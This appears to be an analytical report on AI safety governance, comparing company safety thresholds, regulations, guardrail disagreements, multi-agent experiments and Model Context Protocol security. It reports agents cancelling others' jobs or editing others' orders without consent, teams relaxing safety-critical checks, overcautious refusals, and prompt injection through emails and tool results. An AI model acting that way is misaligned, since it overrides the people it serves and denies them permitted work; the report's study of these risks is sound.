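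One response is to require safeguards unless the developer can show that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI did something similar when it treated GPT-5 as high-risk for biology without definitive evidence. Such a floor could work even with poor measurements, but it would block a lot of legitimate work, as Fable 5's first biology safeguards did.

Even the wording of a threshold can go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that "many models already" gave the kind of help described in its threshold for novel biological weapons, if the threshold was read literally. The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, instead depends on whether a model can replace world-leading specialists. If the industry had adopted the earlier wording as a common floor, companies would have had to renegotiate it within months.

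### How a floor can be too low

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues looked for a threshold that all three companies had already accepted in effect. Let *r* be the normal amount of progress in a year. Anthropic's threshold, double the normal rate for a year, means extra progress of (2 − 1) × *r* = *r*. OpenAI's, five times the normal rate for *m* months, means extra progress of (5 − 1) × *r* × *m*/12 = *r* × *m*/3. The two are equal when *m* is 3. They therefore propose a floor of five times the normal rate for at least three months, which also fits Google DeepMind's vaguer wording.

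One measure of progress is an index that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of it, Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. This speedup didn't cross the floor.

Under this rule, a company that advanced at four times the trend for a whole year would never trigger the floor, even though it would make three extra years' worth of progress, three times what Anthropic's threshold requires. A rule based on total extra progress would close this gap. By that measure, Mythos Preview represented about 0.6 of an extra year, more than halfway to Anthropic's threshold.

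Anterola and colleagues chose a rule conservative enough that every company should be willing to accept it. This is a reasonable first step, since companies are free to be stricter, but it also shows why a floor that needs everyone's agreement tends to be low. A low floor does more harm if companies treat it as a target.

Safety floors for individual models can also fail to cover what several models do together. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that a group of agents with different skills could have abilities that none of them has alone. Each agent might then stay below every threshold while the group passes one. The paper proposes four layers of protection: minimum safety for each agent, rules for the markets in which agents trade, monitoring, and regulation. It is mainly concerned with a future network of agents that together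 match human abilities, but the same gap would exist for any threshold that developers test one model at a time.

### Anthropic's change of course

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the industry's best-known voluntary safety floor, its 2023 commitment to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. In the new policy, Anthropic explains that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The second table shows this case, where one developer keeps its safeguards and the other cuts them. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

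Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. But it now recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, rather than promising to do so itself. Anthropic also promised that if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their protections and delay its own models if necessary. This resembles the strategy in the repeated game and, like it, depends on reliable evidence of what competitors are doing.

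Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's promise had always been weaker than it looked, because a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They worried that other companies would use the policy change as an excuse, but came to see it more favourably, partly because Anthropic also promised regular reports on its overall level of risk. Those reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

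Williams and Freund also note that when crossing a threshold leads to expensive safeguards or a pause, a company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed it. Any industry-wide floor would give every developer that incentive unless someone else ran the tests.

Companies do sometimes take on extra work and delays for safety without being forced. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met a non-binding goal almost three months early by building an automated system at least as good as its paid outside testers at finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a six-week delay to a new model because the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators,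 including METR, "employee-like access" to its models, which could produce the kind of evidence that conditional promises need.

The delay is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the dilemma, in which a developer always cuts back on safety. Amodei hopes it will pressure competitors, but it is too early to know whether any will follow. Anthropic could also abandon the practice on its own, as it did with its promise to pause.

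### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks, which the laws define as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The definition identifies which risks developers must plan for, but doesn't set a maximum level of risk or specify which safeguards are adequate.

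Under SB 53, a developer must describe its own thresholds and comply with its framework. As Anterola and colleagues note, California can penalise a developer for breaking its own rules but not for falling below a shared minimum. A company with strict rules could therefore break the law by doing something that a competitor with looser rules is allowed to do. This gives both companies a reason to promise less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is probably small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

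The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific about measurement. According to METR, companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. Each company still chooses its own levels. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI agreed to sign only the chapter on safety and security.

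SB 53 and the EU's AI Act set a floor for planning and disclosure. Incident reports under these laws could make a stricter floor easier to write, because researchers would be able to replace some of their guesses about cyberattacks with real data.

Amodei wants the US government to go further. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on computing power for AI research, but would prefer that the government block the training and release of new models until developers have suitable safeguards. Amodei suggested that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is justified, though Congress would have to give it that power. House Democrats won a majority in November, and their leader has said that AI regulation will be a top priority.

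A mandatory pause would address Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise, since American competitors would have to stop too, though foreign developers might not. Anthropic's policy therefore recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including the standard of evidence a developer must meet, so that they don't compete to be the most lenient.

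## Do separate guardrails make AI tools unpredictable?

Common rules would make AI tools more predictable only if differences in their current rules cause much of the unpredictability. Researchers have tested parts of this claim since late 2025, some by comparing tools and others by checking whether a tool follows its developer's published rules. Few measured how much a single tool varies between runs, although that variation can distort the other results.

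### Twelve models and 300,000 dilemmas

The largest experiment, reported in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), compared twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. One request was whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones, which pits social equity against business effectiveness. The twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests.

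A Claude model then helped score each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation, or spread, of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure. They counted 1.5 or more as high, which requires at least two models to differ by at least three points, the distance from strong support to neutrality.

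At least two models differed meaningfully on over 220,000 requests, and the models as a group diverged much more sharply on over 70,000. On a question about pricing, Claude Opus 4 argued for equity while GPT-4.1 stressed profit.

These counts would greatly overstate how often the models differ in everyday use, because every request was meant to provoke a conflict. Many requests also came in versions that gave the user strong opinions, to make them harder to answer. The measure uses one score per model, so it can't distinguish lasting differences between models from differences between runs. Claude also supplied the values and did most of the judging, and all twelve models date from 2025 or earlier.

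Some differences did depend on the company, though. A blog post by Zhang and colleagues (2025) reports that Claude models refused potentially problematic requests up to seven times as often as other models, usually explaining why and offering an alternative. OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to refuse outright. Someone who switched from one to the other would probably notice the difference. All twelve models refused more often when a request involved child grooming, so the companies were similarly cautious there without sharing a set of rules.

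### Three guard models and a measure of agreement

Guard models are easier to compare than chatbots because their verdicts are short. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran three guard models on about 308,000 sentences from the web: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came out of academic research. The models are similar in size, so size alone can't explain their differences.

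Raw agreement can be misleading here. If two guards each call 95% of sentences safe, they will agree on most of them even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

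The audit's two human reviewers read 500 of the sentences and agreed on whether to remove the text in 85% of them. But both wanted to keep most of it, so they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.46.

Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge agreed with a kappa of 0.60. Llama Guard agreed less with both, with a kappa of 0.34 for MD-Judge and 0.30 for Qwen3Guard. Stranisci and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the guards' lists of harms. Llama Guard's 14 categories come from Meta's usage policy. Among sentences that older filters had passed, 69% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, whereas 75% of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the way a text represents people. A platform that switched between the two would block noticeably different text,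 even if both worked as intended.

That explanation is plausible, but the audit didn't test it directly. To do that, researchers would have to train the same model on two lists of harms and compare the results. The audit also used sentences from web pages that mention gender or region, and chat requests might produce more or less agreement.

The reviewers would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guards flagged. This isn't a false-alarm rate for a chatbot, because the reviewers were deciding whether to remove text from a collection, and Stranisci and colleagues had deliberately picked many disputed sentences. But the reviewers' disagreements suggest that guards vary partly because some text is hard to judge. The reviewers marked some text about sex work for removal because it objectified the workers, and wanted to keep similar text so that the workers would stay visible.

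### Advertising's version of the problem

Advertisers have a similar problem with "brand safety" services, which rate web pages so that, for example, an airline's advert doesn't appear beside a report of a plane crash. Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, collected ratings from three leading providers, DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and Oracle. Of 3,219 rated news articles, 672 had ratings from more than one provider. The providers disagreed on 23% of the articles that exactly two of them had rated. For 42% of the 89 articles that all three had rated, at least one rating differed from the others.

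Smith and colleagues also used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.53 for the three pairs of providers. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.8, and accept values as low as 0.67 only for tentative conclusions.

The tools disagree partly because they check different categories. Oracle checks 10, DoubleVerify 17 and IAS 29, so IAS has more reasons to flag an article. IAS also doesn't usually give an overall verdict, so Smith and colleagues counted an article as unsafe if IAS had flagged it in any category. That is stricter than many advertisers would be. A brewer, for example, might block articles about drunk driving but be willing to advertise beside one about a protest.

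But the providers also disagreed within categories they shared. Smith and colleagues found 369 cases in which at least one provider had flagged an article for a shared category. The ratings conflicted in 231 of them (63%), including 27 of the 31 hate speech cases. These percentages exclude the many articles that no provider flagged, so they overstate how often the providers disagreed overall. Even so, average alpha within the shared categories was only 0.53. IAS rated one article unsafe for "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" but safe for "Drugs", and gave a story about Samsung phones a high risk rating for drugs.

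The industry used to have a common framework of categories and risk levels, defined by the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, but the alliance closed in August 2024 after a lawsuit from X, formerly Twitter. Smith and colleagues suggest that the lack of a standard contributes to the inconsistency and call for a new one. They may be right, but they had no ratings from when the framework was in use to compare with their own. Their results within shared categories suggest that a new list of categories would make little difference without detailed definitions and worked examples.

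### Five models, one rulebook

Five of the twelve models in the stress test came from OpenAI and share a detailed rulebook, the *Model Spec*, so their answers can show how much disagreement remains under shared rules. Zhang and colleagues had three AI judges check those answers against the *Model Spec* and took the majority verdict.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models complied | At least one failed | All five failed |
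|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Here a failure means the judges found an answer non-compliant or couldn't tell whether it complied. The random sample mainly measures departures from published rules, although its requests were still dilemmas. The second sample shows that models with the same rulebook can also differ greatly.

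Sometimes the rules conflict. The *Model Spec* tells models to assume good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm. If a researcher asks for risky information, refusing may break the first rule and answering may break the second. In other cases, the rules allow more than one response. When a user wanted to make weapons for self-defence from household items, all five models refused. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative, but the judges found every answer compliant.

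The five models might have diverged even more without the rulebook, but nobody trained the same models without it to find out. The models also differ in size and training, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that gaps in the rules are the only cause of the divergence.

The three judges, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also often disagreed. Each read the whole *Model Spec* before judging the same 5,000 answers. Claude flagged 48% of them, o3 36% and Gemini 37%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42. Claude and o3 gave different verdicts on about a third of the answers.

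In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 rated the course acceptable because nothing in it was false, but Claude rated the omissions a failure of factual accuracy. If a vendor's certificate depended on that rating, the vendor could pass or fail depending on which model the auditor used as a judge. A rule such as "ask before permanently deleting a file" would leave less room for disagreement, because an auditor could check the log for a confirmation.

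### The same instructions for different agents

Researchers can isolate the effect of AGENTS.md, the shared instruction file for coding agents, more easily than that of a model specification, because they can remove the file and run the same agent again. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026) did this with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Its main test used 138 programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent tried every task with the developers' file, with a file written by an AI model, and with no file.

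The agents generally followed the files' instructions. They ran more tests and searched more of the project, and they used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it but almost never otherwise. Part of the difference in uv use is probably because projects that mention uv are also the ones that need it.

Following instructions didn't reliably produce better code. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21), and raised costs by up to 19%. The AI-written files lowered the success rate slightly, though not significantly, and raised costs by 20% or more.

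*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller trial, run in July, with 288 scored runs of Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without instructions and 56% with the full context file. Codex passed 59% without instructions and 57% with the file. The trial had only 17 tasks, too few to reliably detect even a ten-point effect. Khatri estimates that doing so would have taken 120 to 200 tasks.

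Khatri's trial offers rare evidence on variation between runs, because each agent tried each task three times under each condition. On most tasks, each agent either passed every time or failed every time. The two agents had similar results, but 6 of the 15 tasks that both attempted had mixed results for only one of them.

One project's instruction file included a warning that its full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt with the file, compared with 3.7 without it. Codex took about the same time with or without instructions. Khatri found this pattern after the fact and in only a handful of tasks, but it suggests that the same warning can change one agent's behavior and not another's.

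Both trials measured whether the code worked, so they are weak evidence of whether agents would obey a rule such as "leave the customer records alone". *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) includes the closest test of a protective rule. It compared giving each member of a group a separate agent with having a single agent, the coordinator, serve everyone. In one setting, the agents filled a shared food order or booked a trip, and one person had a special request, such as having only a side dish.

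Paliskara and colleagues then added house rules through AGENTS.md. One rule for food orders prohibited agents from changing another person's items without permission from that person's agent.

| | Claude Opus 5, before | Claude Opus 5, with house rules | Claude Sonnet 5, before | Claude Sonnet 5, with house rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group honoured the special request | 44% | 58% | 37% | 61% |
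| An agent made at least one edit against the request | 73% | 73% | 74% | 58% |

The rules helped, but the coordinator honoured more requests with Opus 5 (88%) than with Sonnet 5 (75%). The rules also made improper edits less common with only one of the models, although Anthropic developed both.

Enforcing a rule in software may work better than writing it down. Paliskara and colleagues reran the runs in which the group had ignored the request, this time blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the block.

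### Teams with identical guardrails

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of agents all running the same model behaved less ethically than single models across 12 tasks. This suggests that different guardrails are not the main source of trouble between agents. In a follow-up paper, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why the teams behaved worse.

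In one of their tasks, agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

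The agents therefore had to decide how many cases to miss to save money. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points. A developer would have had trouble predicting a team's results from how the model behaved alone, or even from how a team of its copies did on another task.

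Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes that a problem is someone else's job. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, and less likely to fix it if they noticed that it missed patients. Accounting statistically for testing, noticing and fixing removed 84% of the gap. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

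When the manager wrote a safety specification and gave it to the programmers, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by about 15 percentage points on average. Putting one agent in charge of safety raised it by 26 points, and doing both raised it by 32. The specification's effect varied between models. It didn't make agents test more, so it probably just made their decisions more cautious. The manager wrote it for the job at hand, so it was closer to a project brief than to an industry standard.

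Paliskara and colleagues had more success with written rules in a simulated clinic, where patients' agents competed for appointments on a full calendar. At first, the Opus 5 team found timely appointments for 70.5% of urgent patients while also rebooking the people they displaced. Researchers then gave every agent the same procedure, which included an instruction not to put urgent patients on a waiting list or give them a later date. The figure rose to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. The researchers had already seen the mistakes these instructions addressed, which gave them a big advantage over a committee that has to write rules for jobs it hasn't watched.

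Another of their settings shows how differences between models could cause harm. Researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget and could cancel one another's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, depending on the model, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. A scientist used to sharing a machine with Opus 5 agents could unexpectedly have jobs cancelled after a colleague switched to another model. Yet runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work overall than other runs of the same scenario, so the interference may benefit the group even when it harms one user.

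Agents that all respond alike can also cause trouble. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services without seeing one another's choices. The first could complete six jobs and the second two. All nine agents received the same prompt, which in one version included the news that the first service had just completed a job. If every agent acted on that news and chose the first service, the group completed six jobs and left the second service idle. If each had chosen the first service with a probability of 81%, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. Completing all eight required some agents to respond differently to the same information.

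### When tools should differ

Some disagreement between guardrails is useful. Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team behind Qwen3Guard, complains that guard models follow "divergent safety policies" but says that real products need different standards. Its guard therefore has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. A product can treat such content as unsafe in strict mode or safe in loose mode.

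The table gives F1 scores for the largest version of Qwen3Guard on prompts that other organisations had already labelled.

| Test | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Aegis | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9% | 85.6% |

Neither mode performs best on every test, because the people who labelled the tests used different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. A children's app might reasonably use strict mode, while a writing tool for crime novelists might use loose mode. Laws also differ between countries. Qwen3Guard has a category for false claims about government actions, historical events and public figures, and a government that punishes such claims would expect stricter treatment of them than one that protects most political speech.

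Differences that nobody chose are harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues observed that models often seemed to take arbitrary positions when their rules conflicted. Some refused a routine programming request because the Rust language uses the word "unsafe" for certain operations, while smaller models from the same companies answered it. No audience benefits from that refusal. Deliberate caution can also lead to mistaken refusals. For example, the classifier on Claude Opus 4 blocked a request for a synthetic biology study plan because Anthropic had set it to be cautious about the subject.

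A company should therefore be able to explain who benefits when its guardrails differ from those of other companies, and users should be able to learn about the difference before it affects them. For example, the makers of two coding agents could agree to call a setting "safe mode" only if it requires the user's approval before the agent deletes anything, and still choose different defaults.

### What survives of the five premises

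The experiments add little evidence for the premise that people and companies combine many tools. Paliskara and colleagues deliberately put several people's agents in one place, so their results can't show how often this happens outside a laboratory. The evidence for the premise is still mostly counts of products that support MCP.

Good evidence now supports the second premise, that tools follow different rules, for chatbots, guard models and coding agents' permissions. The differences are much smaller on subjects where the companies broadly agree, such as child grooming.

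The third premise, that the differences make behaviour hard to predict, holds mainly for people who switch or combine tools. Srinivasan, Paliskara and their colleagues built each team from a single model, so every member of the sepsis team had the same trained guardrails. Different rules therefore can't explain why that team caught so many fewer cases than a single agent. To find out how much mixed guardrails add to unpredictability, researchers would need to compare teams from one vendor with teams from several, using the same task and equally skilled agents.

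The fourth premise, that this unpredictability causes harm, has the weakest evidence. The cancelled jobs are the closest example, but they happened in simulations and in teams that each used one model. In advertising, Smith and colleagues cite an industry estimate that American news publishers missed out on $2.8 billion in 2019 because of overcautious keyword blocking. That loss came from excessive blocking rather than unpredictability, since three services that agreed perfectly could block just as much.

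Shared rules removed some important differences but left others. They worked best in the clinic, where they specified exactly what agents should do in a familiar situation, and worst when a model had to weigh one broad principle against another. A shared rule about confirming deletions therefore looks more promising than one about being helpful without causing harm, though none of these experiments tested either rule across several companies' products.

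## Does a shared protocol make AI agents safer?

MCP is a good test of whether a shared protocol improves safety. Several competing companies already use it in their products, and its specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any action an agent proposes. It has been public since November 2024, long enough for researchers to look for flaws in hundreds of real servers.

### One tool call, step by step

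An application that uses MCP, such as a chatbot or coding agent, contains a client that connects to servers, which offer tools. A remote server runs on the internet, while a local server is a program on the user's computer, usually with the same access to files as the user.

Suppose the employee from the first section asks an agent to tidy the shared drive, and the drive has a remote MCP server. Under the July 2026 version, the exchange goes like this:

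1. The application contacts the server. If the server requires a login, the employee signs in through a browser and the application receives a token, a digital pass that it attaches to every later request.
2. The application asks which tools the server has. The server lists three, for viewing a folder, moving a file and deleting a file, each with a description in ordinary language.
3. The model reads the employee's request and the list, and writes a call to the deletion tool with the name of an old budget.
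4. The application may show the employee this call and wait for approval.
5. The client sends the call, and the server deletes the file.
6. The server returns a result. The application adds it to the model's working text, and the model decides what to do next.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) set different levels of obligation for these steps.

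| Step | Required | Recommended | Left to the implementer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect | A server that uses MCP's login scheme must accept only tokens issued for it | Remote servers with a login should use that scheme | Whether to have a login |
| List tools | Applications must distrust labels such as "read-only" unless they trust the server | Show the user which tools the model can reach | Which servers to trust |
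| Choose a tool | Nothing | Nothing | The model's judgement |
| Approve | Nothing | Let a person refuse any call, ask before sensitive operations and show the inputs | Which operations are sensitive |
| Carry out | The server must check inputs, control access and limit how often clients call it | The application should set time limits and keep a log | What counts as "proper" access control |
| Return the result | The server must sanitise its output | The application should check the result before the model reads it | How to recognise hostile text |

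MCP therefore does have binding security requirements, contrary to the IETF draft that found none, but several of them are vague. An auditor can easily test whether a server rejects a token issued for a different server, but would find it much harder to test whether access controls are "proper", especially when the login scheme is optional.

The approval step has no binding rule. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) tells applications that they "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but it also says that "must" is binding only in capital letters, and here it is in lower case. A product could therefore comply with MCP whether it asked before every deletion or never asked. A server receives the same message whether or not anyone approved the action, and the specification acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

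The July 2026 version makes it easier for servers themselves to request a user's confirmation. A server may respond to a call with a question, and the application then repeats the call with the user's reply attached. The shared drive's server could return the question "Permanently delete 400 files?" and do nothing until it received an answer. In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the head of product at the database company Supabase welcomed this as a way to confirm queries that would delete data. The server still relies on the application to show the question to a person.

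### Five revisions of the security rules

MCP's maintainers have changed its rules on authorisation, which controls what an application can access, much more than its rules on consent to individual actions. The first revision, in November 2024, had no standard login scheme but already included the lower-case instruction on consent.

In March 2025, the Model Context Protocol added an authorization scheme based on OAuth, which lets people give one app access to their account on another. The same revision introduced annotations, which a server can use to label a tool as read-only or destructive.

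Early versions of the scheme treated each MCP server as its own login service, according to WorkOS, a company that sells login software. The June 2025 revision let a server leave logins to a specialist service and only check the tokens. The revision also required applications to name the server for which they wanted a token, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025). Suppose an agent uses a company's shared drive and a calendar tool from an unknown developer. If the calendar server received a token that also worked on the drive, its developer could read the company's files. A token valid only for the calendar would not give the developer access to the drive.

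In November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) added support for granting permissions in stages. An agent could start with permission to read files and request permission to change them only when it needed to.

The July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol tightened the checks on login services. For example, applications may no longer reuse one service's credentials at another. The revision also removed sessions, so attackers can no longer take one over by stealing its identifier, as the security company Akamai explains. Some of that risk now falls to server developers. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model a reference to it. If the server has no login, anyone who obtains the reference can use the basket. The protocol recommends, but doesn't require, that developers make these references hard to guess and let them expire.

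The approval rule did not change over the same period. The November 2025 page on tools (Model Context Protocol, 2025) makes the same recommendation about human refusal as the July 2026 version. Better authorisation keeps strangers out of the shared drive, but once the employee has granted permission to change files, the token lets the agent move one draft or all 400.

Authorisation also has a gap that matters more as agents work longer on their own. In a roadmap updated on November 16, 2026, Model Context Protocol's maintainers acknowledge that the scheme "assumes a person with a browser at consent time." But an agent may be working overnight, when nobody is there to consent, or may start sub-agents that should have less authority than it has. Many servers work around this with pasted-in keys or long-lived tokens. The maintainers want to give agents their own identities, but they have not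 promised to include this work in the next revision, which they have moved from December 2026 to March 30, 2027.

### Flaws in public servers

Evidence about real servers is recent. *MCP-in-SoS* (March 2026) found no earlier systematic study of code-level flaws in public open-source servers.

The best live test so far is *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), by an independent security researcher. Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and tested 414 of them, of which 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Some of those 380 may still have required another kind of login, such as a fixed key. In the one scan that counted open servers, 106 of 464 (23%) let anyone use their tools without credentials. More worryingly, Padilla found 687 tools across the 640 servers that offered system command execution and required no login.

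Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities, about one for every six servers tested, though a single server can have several. The automated tests raised many more flags, not all of which led to a reported vulnerability. They flagged 38 servers (9%) for command injection, in which a server runs commands it shouldn't.

The 414 servers were not a random sample. An outside estimate in May put the number of public MCP endpoints above 21,000, and the study excluded local servers. Many of the servers were probably short-lived experiments, since 193 of the 464 in one scan had disappeared three days later. The results are therefore a poor guide to the servers of a bank or a large software company. But the servers with critical problems were less likely to be short-lived. Only 9 of those 41 disappeared within the three days (22%), compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%).

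Padilla describes two larger studies that measured less: Zhou and colleagues scanned 7,973 live servers but checked only logins, and Li and Gao studied 67,057 registry entries without contacting any servers.

Other researchers have studied flaws that people had already reported. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) searched CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws, and narrowed 119 records to 24 genuine MCP vulnerabilities by February 2026. Most were of high or critical severity, and they affected applications and shared code libraries as well as servers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar search at about the same time and got 116 records. It counted 35 vulnerabilities in open-source servers alone, and found 18 more in reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. The gap between 24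 and 35 suggests the total depends heavily on what researchers count as an MCP flaw.

The two teams agree more on the kinds of flaw. Command injection and path traversal, in which a server reaches files outside its intended folder, were among the most common in both collections. Of the 53 flaws that Shi and colleagues studied, 27 were command injection and 9 were path traversal. In 43 of the 53 (81%), a server passed input to a sensitive operation without checking it properly.

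Programmers made these mistakes long before MCP existed. A server that contains them now also violates MCP's requirement to check inputs. The requirement is sound, but anyone can publish a server without showing that it complies.

### Hostile text from one tool to another

Even servers without flaws can be dangerous in combination. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) warns that the planted instructions that input guardrails look for can also arrive in emails or customer support tickets. In MCP, the text of an email reaches the model as a tool result, alongside the employee's own request. If the agent is also connected to the shared drive, a hostile email could lead it to delete files there. The deletion would be authorised, and both servers would have worked correctly.

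A company's own email connector would deliver the same hostile text. MCP adds to the danger mainly by making tools easier to connect. If five of an agent's tools bring in text from outside and four can change or send data, there are 5 × 4 = 20 routes from hostile text to a harmful action. Adding one more tool of each kind raises the total to 6 × 5 = 30. Access controls on individual servers don't cover these combinations, so the application or the model has to cover them. Shi and colleagues add that a standard design helps attackers reuse one attack against many servers.

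The common format can also carry warnings. Shi and colleagues rewrote tool descriptions to include each tool's risks and the requests the model should reject. They also tried a reflection step, in which the model reconsiders a call before making it. They tested both on GPT-4o with 792 malicious requests, covering 130 tools from 45 servers. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Warning in the tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
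|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 2.2% |
| General warning | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Warning about the wrong risk | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| Warning about the right risk | 6.7% | 0.04% |

Even a warning about the wrong risk worked better than a general one, so the warnings may have helped mostly by making the model more cautious. Reflection alone helped more than any warning alone, and application developers can add a reflection step without changing the protocol.

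GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may resist more of these attacks without help. The malicious requests came from the user, so the experiment didn't test the hostile email. A malicious server writes its own descriptions, so it can leave out the warning.

Few developers use the format this way. Shi and colleagues examined the descriptions of 1,856 tools and found that 7% mentioned security restrictions or misuse, while 325 of the tools (18%) had annotations. There is still plenty of interest in adding more labels. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) counts five separate proposals.

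### How fast fixes spread

A shared protocol lets its maintainers fix some problems once for everyone. When they removed sessions, they removed the associated risk from the design of every server that adopts the new version. Model Context Protocol reports that the four main software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code developers use to build servers and applications, supported the July revision on the day it came out. Together, these SDKs have close to half a billion downloads a month.

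Most of the known flaws are in individual servers, where each maintainer has to make a separate repair. Shi and colleagues found that maintainers had issued fixes for 41 of the 53 flaws, after an average of 37.3 days. The other 12 had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the study ended. Across all 53, the average was therefore

(41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3) / 53 ≈ 50 days,

and still rising, because those 12 remained open. Four of the fixes also failed to stop the attack, which left 16 of the 53 flaws (30%) exploitable. The repairs were often substantial, with an average of about 204 changed lines of code.

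These times end when the maintainer publishes a fix. Users are protected only once they install it, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how long that takes. Padilla found that some developers repaired a flaw within a day of hearing about it, while others didn't respond for weeks or had abandoned projects that were still online.

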